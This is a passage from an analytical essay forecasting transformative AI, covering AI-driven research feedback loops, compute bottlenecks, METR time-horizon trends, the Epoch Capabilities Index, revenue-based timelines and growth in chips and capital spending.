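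The delay doesn't appear in the formula either, but it limits how fast the amplification can happen. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of an extra improvement can grow by at most a factor of *R* in each period *τ*. Burtsev's scenarios mostly use a delay of half a year. With that delay and *R* = 1.2, the effect takes at least 1.9 years to double. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold and see nothing unusual in its benchmark results for some time. A loop that has only just crossed the threshold might add little progress within five years.

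In one of Burtsev's scenarios, *R* rises modestly above 1 and falls below it again well before AGI. The system still reaches AGI after 12.9 years, compared with 24 without feedback, because it keeps the capability it gained. A benchmark trend alone would not reveal this rise and fall. Burtsev recommends measuring the strength of feedback and the rising difficulty of research over several development cycles. Ord shows that a strict explosion depends on returns at every later level of capability, including levels nobody has yet observed, so even good measurements would not settle whether one is coming.

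### Labour and experiment compute

Shorter cycles would help little if researchers had to wait for chips. At one extreme, labour and experiment compute are perfect substitutes, so enough careful thought can replace any number of experiments. At the other extreme, they are perfect complements, so every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, and extra researchers add nothing without extra chips.

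Economists describe the range between these extremes with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs uses *σ*% more compute per researcher. Perfect complements have a *σ* of 0 and perfect substitutes an infinite one. A standard formula for research effort *F*, with compute *K* and labour *L* weighted equally, is

*F* = (½*K*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*) + ½*L*^((*σ*−1)/*σ*))^(*σ*/(*σ*−1)).

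The table gives the effort that results from adding labour while compute stays fixed, starting from an effort of 1.

| *σ* | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 500 |

When *σ* is below 1, the stock of compute caps research effort. At *σ* = 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could at most double that effort.

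Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for a software explosion on a fixed stock of chips. If *σ* is above 1, *r* must exceed 1, as in the basic model. If *σ* is exactly 1, *r* times the weight of labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights *r* must exceed 2. If *σ* is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

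*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explicitly leaves out shortages of experiment and training compute, so the 49% of its simulations that produce an explosion assume that neither shortage slows progress. Cunningham and colleagues point out that shortages of human labour, or of compute for running AI researchers, could also weaken the feedback loop.

### Whitfill and Wu's two estimates

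Whitfill and Wu estimated *σ* from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between researchers and compute as prices changed. They used 27 yearly observations across the four companies between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research compute by the amount of computation, the estimate was 2.58, which means that companies can easily substitute labour for compute. When they instead measured it by how many training runs at the scale of the best current models the compute could support, the estimate was −0.10. The model does not allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On that measure, labour and compute are close to perfect complements.

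The estimates differ because computation became cheaper while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. The price of computation fell steeply relative to wages over the decade, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it. If an input takes a larger share of spending as it gets cheaper, companies must be using it in place of other inputs. But the best models grew so quickly that the cost of one experiment at their scale rose faster than wages. If companies spend a larger share on an input even as it gets more expensive, they probably can't replace it with other inputs.

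Neither estimate is reliable. The first rests on better data, but controlling for the size of training runs changed it, which should not have happened if it were correctly specified. The second has a serious data problem. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumes a constant number of frontier experiments, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. They also had to estimate many of the wages, and their headcounts include staff who do no research.

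*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as frontier models grow, but it is unclear whether experiments do. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, proposes settling such disputes by experiment.

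### How researchers could economise on experiments

Whitfill and Wu give several reasons why labour might substitute for compute. A good researcher can learn more from the same chips by generating better ideas, dropping weak ones early and designing tests carefully. Small trials can also show which large experiments are worth running. Sceptics reply that some ideas have to be tested at scale eventually, however well researchers choose them.

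Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict large ones. If results at a thousandth of the frontier scale carry over, a laboratory can test a thousand ideas with the compute of one full-sized run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. But if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the limit on research effort would keep rising. Even a one-time improvement could mean reaching a nearby threshold sooner, because the same chips would support more useful tests.

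Recent data from OpenAI suggest that the constraint matters in practice. According to Naam, the company used 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take more than a thousand times as many tokens. But the comparison doesn't show whether the experiments became more informative or how many of the tokens were used for research. A company that used AI mainly to choose better experiments could progress faster without running many more.

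### Limits on adding agents

A million researchers would not be a million times as productive as one, even if they all had enough compute. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, gives the example of a factory that makes robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test improvements in several rounds. Some steps in AI research must also be done in sequence. Parts of a training run must wait for earlier parts, and more chips allow more runs side by side without making each one faster. Researchers also have to avoid duplicating work, learn from one another's results and combine what they find.

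In the basic model, a low *λ* makes extra researchers less useful, but enough of them can still produce any rate of progress. Trammell argues instead that there is a ceiling on how much research effort can be used at any moment, which rises with better tools for dividing and coordinating the work. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the standard results hold. If it rises more slowly than the supply but faster than the technology improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it rises just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation makes progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

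AI researchers might start with a much higher ceiling than human researchers, because new copies don't need years of training and can share code and experiment logs directly. For short timelines, this higher starting point could matter more than how the ceiling rises later. Trammell also notes that copies of one model tend to share the same biases. He thinks two physicists as different as Einstein and Bohr may have made faster progress on quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

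Naam thinks returns to more agents are far lower than the growth models assume. Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, and Naam cites a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues in which doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. He reads the clearest experiments with larger teams as showing that gains on hard problems grow only logarithmically with the number of agents, or more slowly. If output is proportional to the logarithm of the team's size, going from 10,000 agents to 20,000 raises it by only about 7.5%. The feedback loop then slows down if each doubling of software efficiency takes over 7.5% more research than the last. Later doublings of the team add an even smaller percentage.

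His evidence may soon be out of date, because companies have only recently begun to train models to work together. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* describes how OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents, with tools for exchanging messages. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved a famous open problem in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem, in an 88-hour run. We can't tell from the number of agents how much each contributed, as Naam points out, and a smaller team might have succeeded more slowly. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that large teams are useful only for easy problems. Understanding AI expects swarms to achieve substantially more in a given time, "at least up to a point".

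### Lambert and Patel

Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, doubts that even large numbers of agents can do the most important part of AI research. He argued earlier, in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, that the *AI 2027* scenario would not come true. He accepts in Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* that AI is becoming central to its own development, but expects friction to absorb a growing share of the gains.

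Lambert's main argument is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, but building a leading model is more complex because it means improving many things at once without damaging any of them. A lower error also does not guarantee a model that people find more useful. He puts more than 90% of the difficulty of post-training, the stage after pretraining, in the last 1–3% of performance. He also remembers earlier hype about software that would design neural networks automatically, which never changed his own work as a researcher.

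Supervision adds another limit. A researcher can get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people can find useful work for 30 or 40 every day, and hardly anyone for 300. Lambert compares this to Amdahl's law in computing, by which the part of a task that cannot run in parallel limits the total speedup. If agents could split up 90% of a project but the rest had to go through one person at the usual speed, the project could go at most ten times as fast. Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem. He also mentions competition for compute inside companies but does not consider it a large obstacle.

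Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast on AI, takes nearly the opposite view of research. In an argument quoted by the blog Noahpinion, he compares AI research to mathematics, where AI has succeeded by being very persistent and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields. In every field where AI can check answers and practise thousands of times, it has gone from worse than most people to better than the best within a few years, and Patel believes AI research is one of these fields. An automated researcher would work around the clock at about ten times human speed, so it would do roughly 50 times as much work each week as a human.

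Patel's argument is strongest for the parts of AI research with a clear measure of success, such as making training cheaper, and Lambert largely agrees that AI will automate those. They disagree about whether researchers can break the rest down into problems that a computer can check. Mathematics is also an unusually favourable comparison, because checking a formal proof takes little compute, while checking an idea about training a large model can take a lot.

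The effect of 50 times as much work therefore depends on *σ*. With compute fixed and the same weights as in the table, it would raise research effort about 16-fold at *σ* = 2, sevenfold at *σ* = 1 and slightly less than twofold at *σ* = 0.5. Patel's estimate avoids one of Naam's objections because much of the extra work comes from each researcher working faster and for longer, which creates less duplication than adding people. Experiments would still take as long as before.

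### Fast progress without an explosion

Even Lambert, who expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight, thinks AI could soon replace most remote workers, which he treats as the everyday meaning of AGI. Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, expects the present steady pace to make AI superhuman in most fields within relatively few years. Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speedup would be dangerous, because each year would bring what human researchers alone would achieve in a decade.

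Suppose transformative AI is eight years away at the pace of human research, and AI takes over the research after three years. If scarce compute then limits the speedup to a factor of two, transformative AI arrives after five and a half years, provided companies keep adding enough chips and researchers to offset the growing difficulty of research. With a tenfold speedup, it arrives after three and a half years. Even an instantaneous intelligence explosion would save only another six months. If transformative AI is instead twenty years away at the human pace, it arrives after eleven and a half years with a twofold speedup and after slightly less than five with a tenfold one.

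## Trend data: how soon steady progress would reach the threshold

To estimate when transformative AI will arrive without assuming an intelligence explosion, a forecaster needs a measure of progress, its current growth rate, and the level that counts as transformative. Many forecasters use METR's time horizon because it is measured in hours of skilled human work, a unit that is meaningful outside AI. If the horizon keeps doubling at a constant rate, it will reach a month of work one to two years after April 2026 and a year of work roughly two to four years after that date. The harder step is getting from an AI that completes long, well-defined software tasks to one that transforms the economy.

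### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, all with results that a computer can check. For most of them, METR paid skilled professionals with about five years' experience to do the task, and took the geometric mean of the successful attempts as its length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve in which the probability of success is

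*p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve passes through 80%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are how long the task takes a person, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of about that length. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and somebody familiar with it would often need less time.

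| Model | Released | 50% horizon, first task suite | 50% horizon, newer suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 3 h 34 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | | about 12 hours |
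| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | | at least 16 hours |

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. Benjamin Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the longest task takes about 30 hours. When a model succeeds at most of the tasks, the results give little evidence of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half. The figure for Mythos Preview is therefore a lower limit.

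If time horizons double every four months, the best models of November 2026 would have horizons of more than 50 hours, longer than any task in the suite. That month METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgement.

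### Competing doubling times

METR's first analysis found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) moved to the newer suite in January, the doubling time was 196 days (about six and a half months) for the whole series, 131 days (a little over four months) for models released since 2023, and 89 days for those released since 2024.

The choice of tasks accounts for some of the difference. On the old suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new suite lowered METR's horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper for the same models. The 89-day figure covers the shortest period and predates a correction in March 2026 that lowered recent values. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the corrected horizon of Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, down from 14.5.

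Still, several analyses find that the pace has increased. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. These figures could reflect either superexponential growth or a single switch to a faster exponential. *METR Time Horizons* interprets the newer data as a single switch, from growth of about 3 times a year before 2024 to 10 times a year since. It attributes the change to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, and expects slower growth once this training takes up a sizable share of compute spending. METR's own comparison, on data up to March 2025, found that an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

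A doubling may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, so extending a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This made progress easier for GPT-4's successors, but it can't explain the recent pace. Horizons grew from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to twelve with Opus 4.6 in less than a year, which is 3.6 doublings of a little over three months each, and all of that growth came after the easier range.

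Errors in the human times matter less for the doubling time than for the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that no human completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One possible bias remains untested. If METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, their times would make those tasks look easier than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong.

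### Extrapolation without acceleration

Full-time work is about 167 hours a month, or 2,000 hours a year. A 16-hour horizon would have to grow 10.4 times to reach a work-month, which takes 3.4 doublings, and 125 times to reach a work-year, which takes 7.0. At 80% success, Mythos Preview's horizon is about 3.1 hours, so reaching the same targets would take 5.8 and 9.3 doublings. The table gives the number of months from April 2026 to each target and the resulting date.

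| Target | Doublings | One every 89 days | One every 4 months | One every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month at 50% | 3.4 | 10 (February 2027) | 14 (June 2027) | 24 (April 2028) |
| Work-year at 50% | 7.0 | 20 (December 2027) | 28 (August 2028) | 49 (May 2030) |
| Work-month at 80% | 5.8 | 17 (September 2027) | 23 (March 2028) | 40 (August 2029) |
| Work-year at 80% | 9.3 | 27 (July 2028) | 37 (May 2029) | 65 (September 2031) |

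Every date in the table falls within five years of late 2026, and none depends on AI speeding up its own development. The table also leaves out the argument that horizons must eventually grow faster than the current trend, and the possibility that slower growth in compute will make them grow more slowly.

Uncertainty about the starting point changes the dates by months rather than years. A 2.3-fold difference in the starting horizon is 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the four-month pace and eight at the seven-month pace. Todd guessed from other benchmark scores that the true 50% horizon of Mythos Preview was around 40 hours, which would also bring each 50% date forward about five months at the four-month pace. The doubling time matters more, particularly for distant targets. The 80% horizon reaches a work-year more than three years later at the slowest pace in the table than at the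 fastest.

In the same essay, written in spring 2026, Todd proposed a test of whether progress was accelerating. He expected Mythos Preview to have an 80% horizon of about six hours, which would have meant six months of progress in two months. The measured value was about half that, which put the model roughly on the existing trend, given a doubling time of four months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the value as 4 hours, which would put the model slightly ahead of the trend but well short of Todd's forecast.

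Todd doesn't think a short timeline requires an intelligence explosion. He expects that current trends, even without accelerating, would probably lead to something like AGI, and then to an intelligence explosion, in three to four years. An acceleration could shorten this to one or two.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI, which draws on 37 benchmarks, offers a second trend. According to Todd, Epoch believes that it has risen faster since early 2024. Epoch puts the pace since then at about 14 to 15 points a year. Outside estimates put Mythos Preview at around 161 points, close to that trend. (Anthropic's internal version of the index has risen faster since late 2025, which METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines.)

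The two measures show a similar pace of progress. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.0 to 4.3 months, close to METR's figure for models since 2023. But this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both measures depend largely on work a computer can grade, and models that do well on one set of such tests usually do well on others.

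Extrapolating the ECI can't give a date until someone chooses which score counts as transformative. A threshold of 180 points would be about 16 months from the level of Mythos Preview, and one of 220 points about four years. The index gives no reason to prefer either threshold, because its points aren't tied to how much of the economy's work a model could do. Naam's rule converts a time horizon of one work-month at 80% success to about 190 points, but using that as the threshold only repeats the earlier time-horizon extrapolation and adds the rule's uncertainty.

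### Erdil's choice of trend

A more fundamental objection is that the forecast depends on which trend is extrapolated. Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, points out that no benchmark measures the ability to automate remote work, the threshold he uses. Extrapolating a general sense of how impressive AI is gives a date within a few years, whereas extrapolating labour's share of the US economy, which has barely moved, gives a century or more.

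Erdil prefers to use revenue, particularly Nvidia's, since buyers across the industry pay for its products. He estimates that jobs people can do from home account for about $7.4 trillion of wages a year in the United States and perhaps $20 trillion worldwide, and he uses the worldwide figure as the revenue that would correspond to full automation of remote work. Spending on Nvidia's AI chips was about $100 billion in 2024. Reaching $20 trillion would require a 200-fold increase, or 7.6 doublings, which would take seven to eight years at roughly one doubling a year.

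He considers even this too fast, because rapid revenue growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but after the dotcom boom its growth fell to about 10% a year. His median estimate for full automation of remote work was about 20 years, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within ten. He also got about 20 years when he separately estimated how long it would take until the world could afford enough chips to match the computing power of all human brains.

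On Erdil's measure, short timelines require acceleration. He says the usual case for timelines much shorter than ten years depends on a sudden tenfold speedup from AI doing its own research. He put the chance of a software-driven speedup of that size, on a nearly fixed stock of chips, at about 10% over the following decade. METR's trend leads to the opposite conclusion, because on that measure only a few doublings remain and each takes months.

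Revenue is a useful measure because customers pay only for AI that helps in practice, including with messy work. But Erdil's revenue threshold may be too high, because competition could hold the price of AI work far below the wages it replaces. If automating all remote work required only a tenth as much revenue as he assumes, revenue would need to double 4.3 times rather than 7.6, which would take a little over four years at his steady growth rate. The slowdown he expected also had not appeared a year later. Todd calculates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the increase came from Anthropic, which was growing faster than OpenAI and gaining market share, so Todd warns that overall growth might slow once Anthropic makes up the larger part of the total.

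### An inflection in place of an exponential

The first half of an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, looks like an exponential, so progress that looks exponential might be about to level off. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to the 15 leading models in METR's data up to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November 2025. They estimated that the curve's inflection point, where growth begins to slow, had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The sigmoid fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340.

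The comparison of errors unfairly favours the sigmoid, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They fitted their curve by minimising errors in the horizon, which gives most weight to the newest models, while METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The sigmoid also has more parameters, and they tested it only on the data they had used to fit it. METR adds that any S-curve fitted to data from its early, rising part is unstable, because small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings.

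Later models don't fit the curve. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5 came out two months after that point with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so if the curve passes near GPT-5, the curve's ceiling is below about four and a half hours. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that when the paper appeared. The newer suite gives GPT-5 a longer horizon, which would raise the ceiling to about seven hours, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16.

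Ge and colleagues propose a second model, which is harder to test. It treats capability as the product of two technologies, the base language model and the training that teaches it to reason step by step, each with its own S-curve. The base model's curve has its inflection in November 2024, just after the first reasoning models appeared, and the reasoning curve has its inflection in June 2026. They prove that if several such curves have inflections spread out over time, their product can grow roughly exponentially until the last inflection and then level off.

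This model's projection stays close to METR's old exponential until about July 2026, so we can't tell from AI systems released in early 2026 whether a plateau followed. Both projections were too low for those systems, however. GPT-5's time horizon was 3 hours 34 minutes on the newer suite. Doubling every seven months from there would have given about six and a half hours in February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR's November update found continued exponential gains, which are further evidence against an early plateau, although only a few months had passed since the predicted slowdown.

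The second model does reveal an assumption behind the extrapolation. If reasoning training became the main source of progress just as gains from larger base models were fading, the smooth trend came from successive breakthroughs and will continue only if another arrives in time. Ge and colleagues leave open whether one will, and call continued exponential improvement plausible.

### Reliability

An AI that fails half the time can still be useful if somebody can easily check its work. For a month-long project, checking may take days and a failure may waste the month, so employers would usually want a higher success rate, which puts the threshold considerably further away. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes for that model, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. For Mythos Preview, the 80% horizon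 is about a fifth of the 50% horizon. In the table, moving from 50% to 80% delays the threshold by about nine months at the four-month pace and sixteen at the seven-month pace.

The requirement gets much harder to meet if the success rate must be above 80%. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's formula gives a rough estimate. With horizons of 16 hours at 50% and 3.1 hours at 80%, *β* is about 0.84, and success reaches 99% only on tasks of around four minutes. A work-month at 99% would then be about 11 doublings away, which would take 45 months at the four-month pace (until January 2030) or about six and a half years at the seven-month pace.

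This calculation extrapolates well beyond the data. It would be too pessimistic if a few tasks were broken, and many long projects also allow for mistakes because the worker can fix them before the end. METR found that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends and expects the same at higher success rates. If so, requiring more reliability adds a fixed number of doublings without changing how fast they happen. At the faster pace, steady progress could still reach the threshold within a few years, but at the slower pace even a work-month at 99% reliability falls outside a short timeline.

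### Well-specified and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and a computer can score them. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives this as a main reason the trend doesn't imply AGI within five years, with AGI defined as AI that can replace most remote workers. METR rated the messiness of its longer tasks on a scale from 0 to 16. The tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any of these tasks require things like negotiating with a supplier or finding out what a colleague wants.

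METR agrees that agents do worse on messier tasks, and found in later work that their performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic check. But in its first study, the trend was fairly consistent across the levels of messiness it could test. That suggests progress on messier tasks lags by a constant amount, but it is weak evidence about work messier than anything in the suite. METR's November update covers messier work. Models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of the evaluations clearly useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

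Records from inside AI companies allow a rough estimate of the gap between benchmark results and real work. Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on real tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI. If real work followed the same trend with a delay, it would reach those benchmark estimates after a little over five doublings, or about 20 months at one doubling every four months.

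Some of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure task length. Company researchers know their projects, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the relevant field might need as little as a tenth of the time METR's contractors take. That would explain more than three of the five doublings, although it wouldn't make the AI any more useful to the researchers.

Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work rose far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. But agents did improve on longer tasks. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the share of tasks they complete without help rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to each month's two figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes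 in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling roughly every five months. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, which fits Naam's finding.

Two data points a year are thin evidence, and the 80% figures lie outside the range of the data. If the figures are right, though, AI has become much better at long research tasks while still failing at many short ones. One reason may be the mix of work, since agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models. If it doubles every five months, the 50% horizon on OpenAI's real research would reach a work-month around May 2029 and a work-year in late 2030. At its recent pace, the 80% horizon would not reach either length within a short timeline.

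### From long software tasks to transformative AI

Steady progress would produce AI that can do a month of well-specified software work, probably in 2027 or 2028 with a 50% success rate and in 2028 or 2029 with an 80% success rate. METR similarly predicted in its first study that AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks by 2030. Such an AI might transform the software industry, but the gains would have to extend to most other kinds of work to transform the whole economy.

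METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. A field where horizons are 100 times shorter is 6.6 doublings behind, which puts a one-work-month horizon at 80% success 12.4 doublings beyond the level of April 2026. If horizons double every four months, AI reaches that threshold in mid-2030, still within a short timeline. If they double every seven months, it does so in 2033. If horizons are 1,000 times shorter instead of 100, the threshold comes another 13 months later at the faster pace and almost two years later at the slower one.

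These dates assume that the lagging fields improve at the same rate as the others. Second Thoughts compares fields to manufactured goods, whose costs fall at different speeds as production grows. Wind turbines, for example, have become cheaper more slowly than transistors. AI may likewise improve more slowly at work that a computer can't check. If horizons in the lagging field doubled once a year, the same 12.4 doublings would take until 2038.

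Companies would also need time to put the AI to use, and capability trends don't measure that time. Faster AI research wouldn't necessarily shorten it, but could speed up progress in the lagging fields. A forecaster who expects AI capabilities in those fields to double only once a year would have to assume this speedup to predict transformative AI within five years.

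## Input data: what steady progress consumes and what could slow it

Extrapolated dates depend on AI continuing to improve at its recent pace. Companies have sustained that pace by multiplying their compute and spending, and they can't keep doing both every year for long. Once these inputs grow more slowly, software research has to speed up to keep overall progress steady. AI's own research labour is the most likely source of that speedup.

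### Compute, power and money

Training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total, according to the November update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). The 90% confidence interval is four- to sixfold a year. The recent trend is less certain, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had little data on closed models released after early 2025.

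Spending accounts for about three quarters of the doublings in compute. The cost of a leading training run has risen 3.5-fold a year, while the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold. Together, these increases roughly account for the fivefold annual growth in compute. If costs kept rising at that rate, a leading training run would cost about $43 billion three years after one that cost $1 billion.

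OpenAI is the only leading laboratory that has published its data-centre capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into a 17-fold increase in computing power over two years, to the equivalent of about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips. By November 2026, the Colossus 2 data centre of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in Memphis alone had the equivalent of 1.5 million. Epoch AI found that the record for the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

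Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their planned spending for the whole year at $720–740 billion, up from the roughly $640 billion planned as of January.

The laboratories' revenue has grown faster still. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI calculates that this rate, sustained for a year, would mean about 80-fold growth. In *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026), Reuters put the figure above $65 billion at the end of July, so growth from April to July was slower, at closer to tenfold a year. Axios, in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (September 2026), reported a similar figure for OpenAI but relied on unnamed sources.

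### What could slow the inputs

Chip production is growing more slowly than the compute of the leading laboratories. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth shows some signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI doesn't consider them statistically significant, and they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. By contrast, the computing power of the Google chips that Broadcom ships doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

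So far, OpenAI and Anthropic have increased their compute faster than the rest of the industry by using a larger share of the world's chips. Together they had about 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, they will reach that share in about three years. After that, their compute can hardly grow faster than the world's. To sustain fourfold growth, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop abruptly, because even constant spending would add to the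 stock of chips for years.

Money may become scarce sooner than that. Over the year to September 2026, the four big companies had $62 billion left after capital spending, 70% less than a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Google and Meta spent more than they took in. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) attributes this partly to slower growth in Google's search business, so investors weren't reacting only to AI spending. The companies can also borrow. They and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of the year, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*.

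Fortune (2026) reported in July that analysts expected the four companies' capital spending to grow 31% in 2027, to nearly $950 billion. That growth is well below the current rate, but if chips keep improving at their recent pace, it would buy about twice as much new computing power as in 2026. Spending $1,163 billion, the top of Bank of America's estimate, would buy about 2.4 times as much as in 2026. Such forecasts may again be too low, since the companies raised their 2026 plans during the year and all expect to spend considerably more in 2027. New spenders are also joining them, including SpaceX, which rents some of its data centres to Anthropic and plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

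More money doesn't immediately produce more compute. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies are already deciding much of the capacity they will have in 2028. Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, even though it had more demand than it could serve. Todd notes that the price of renting AI chips, which had been falling by about 30% a year, rose by 30% in early 2026.

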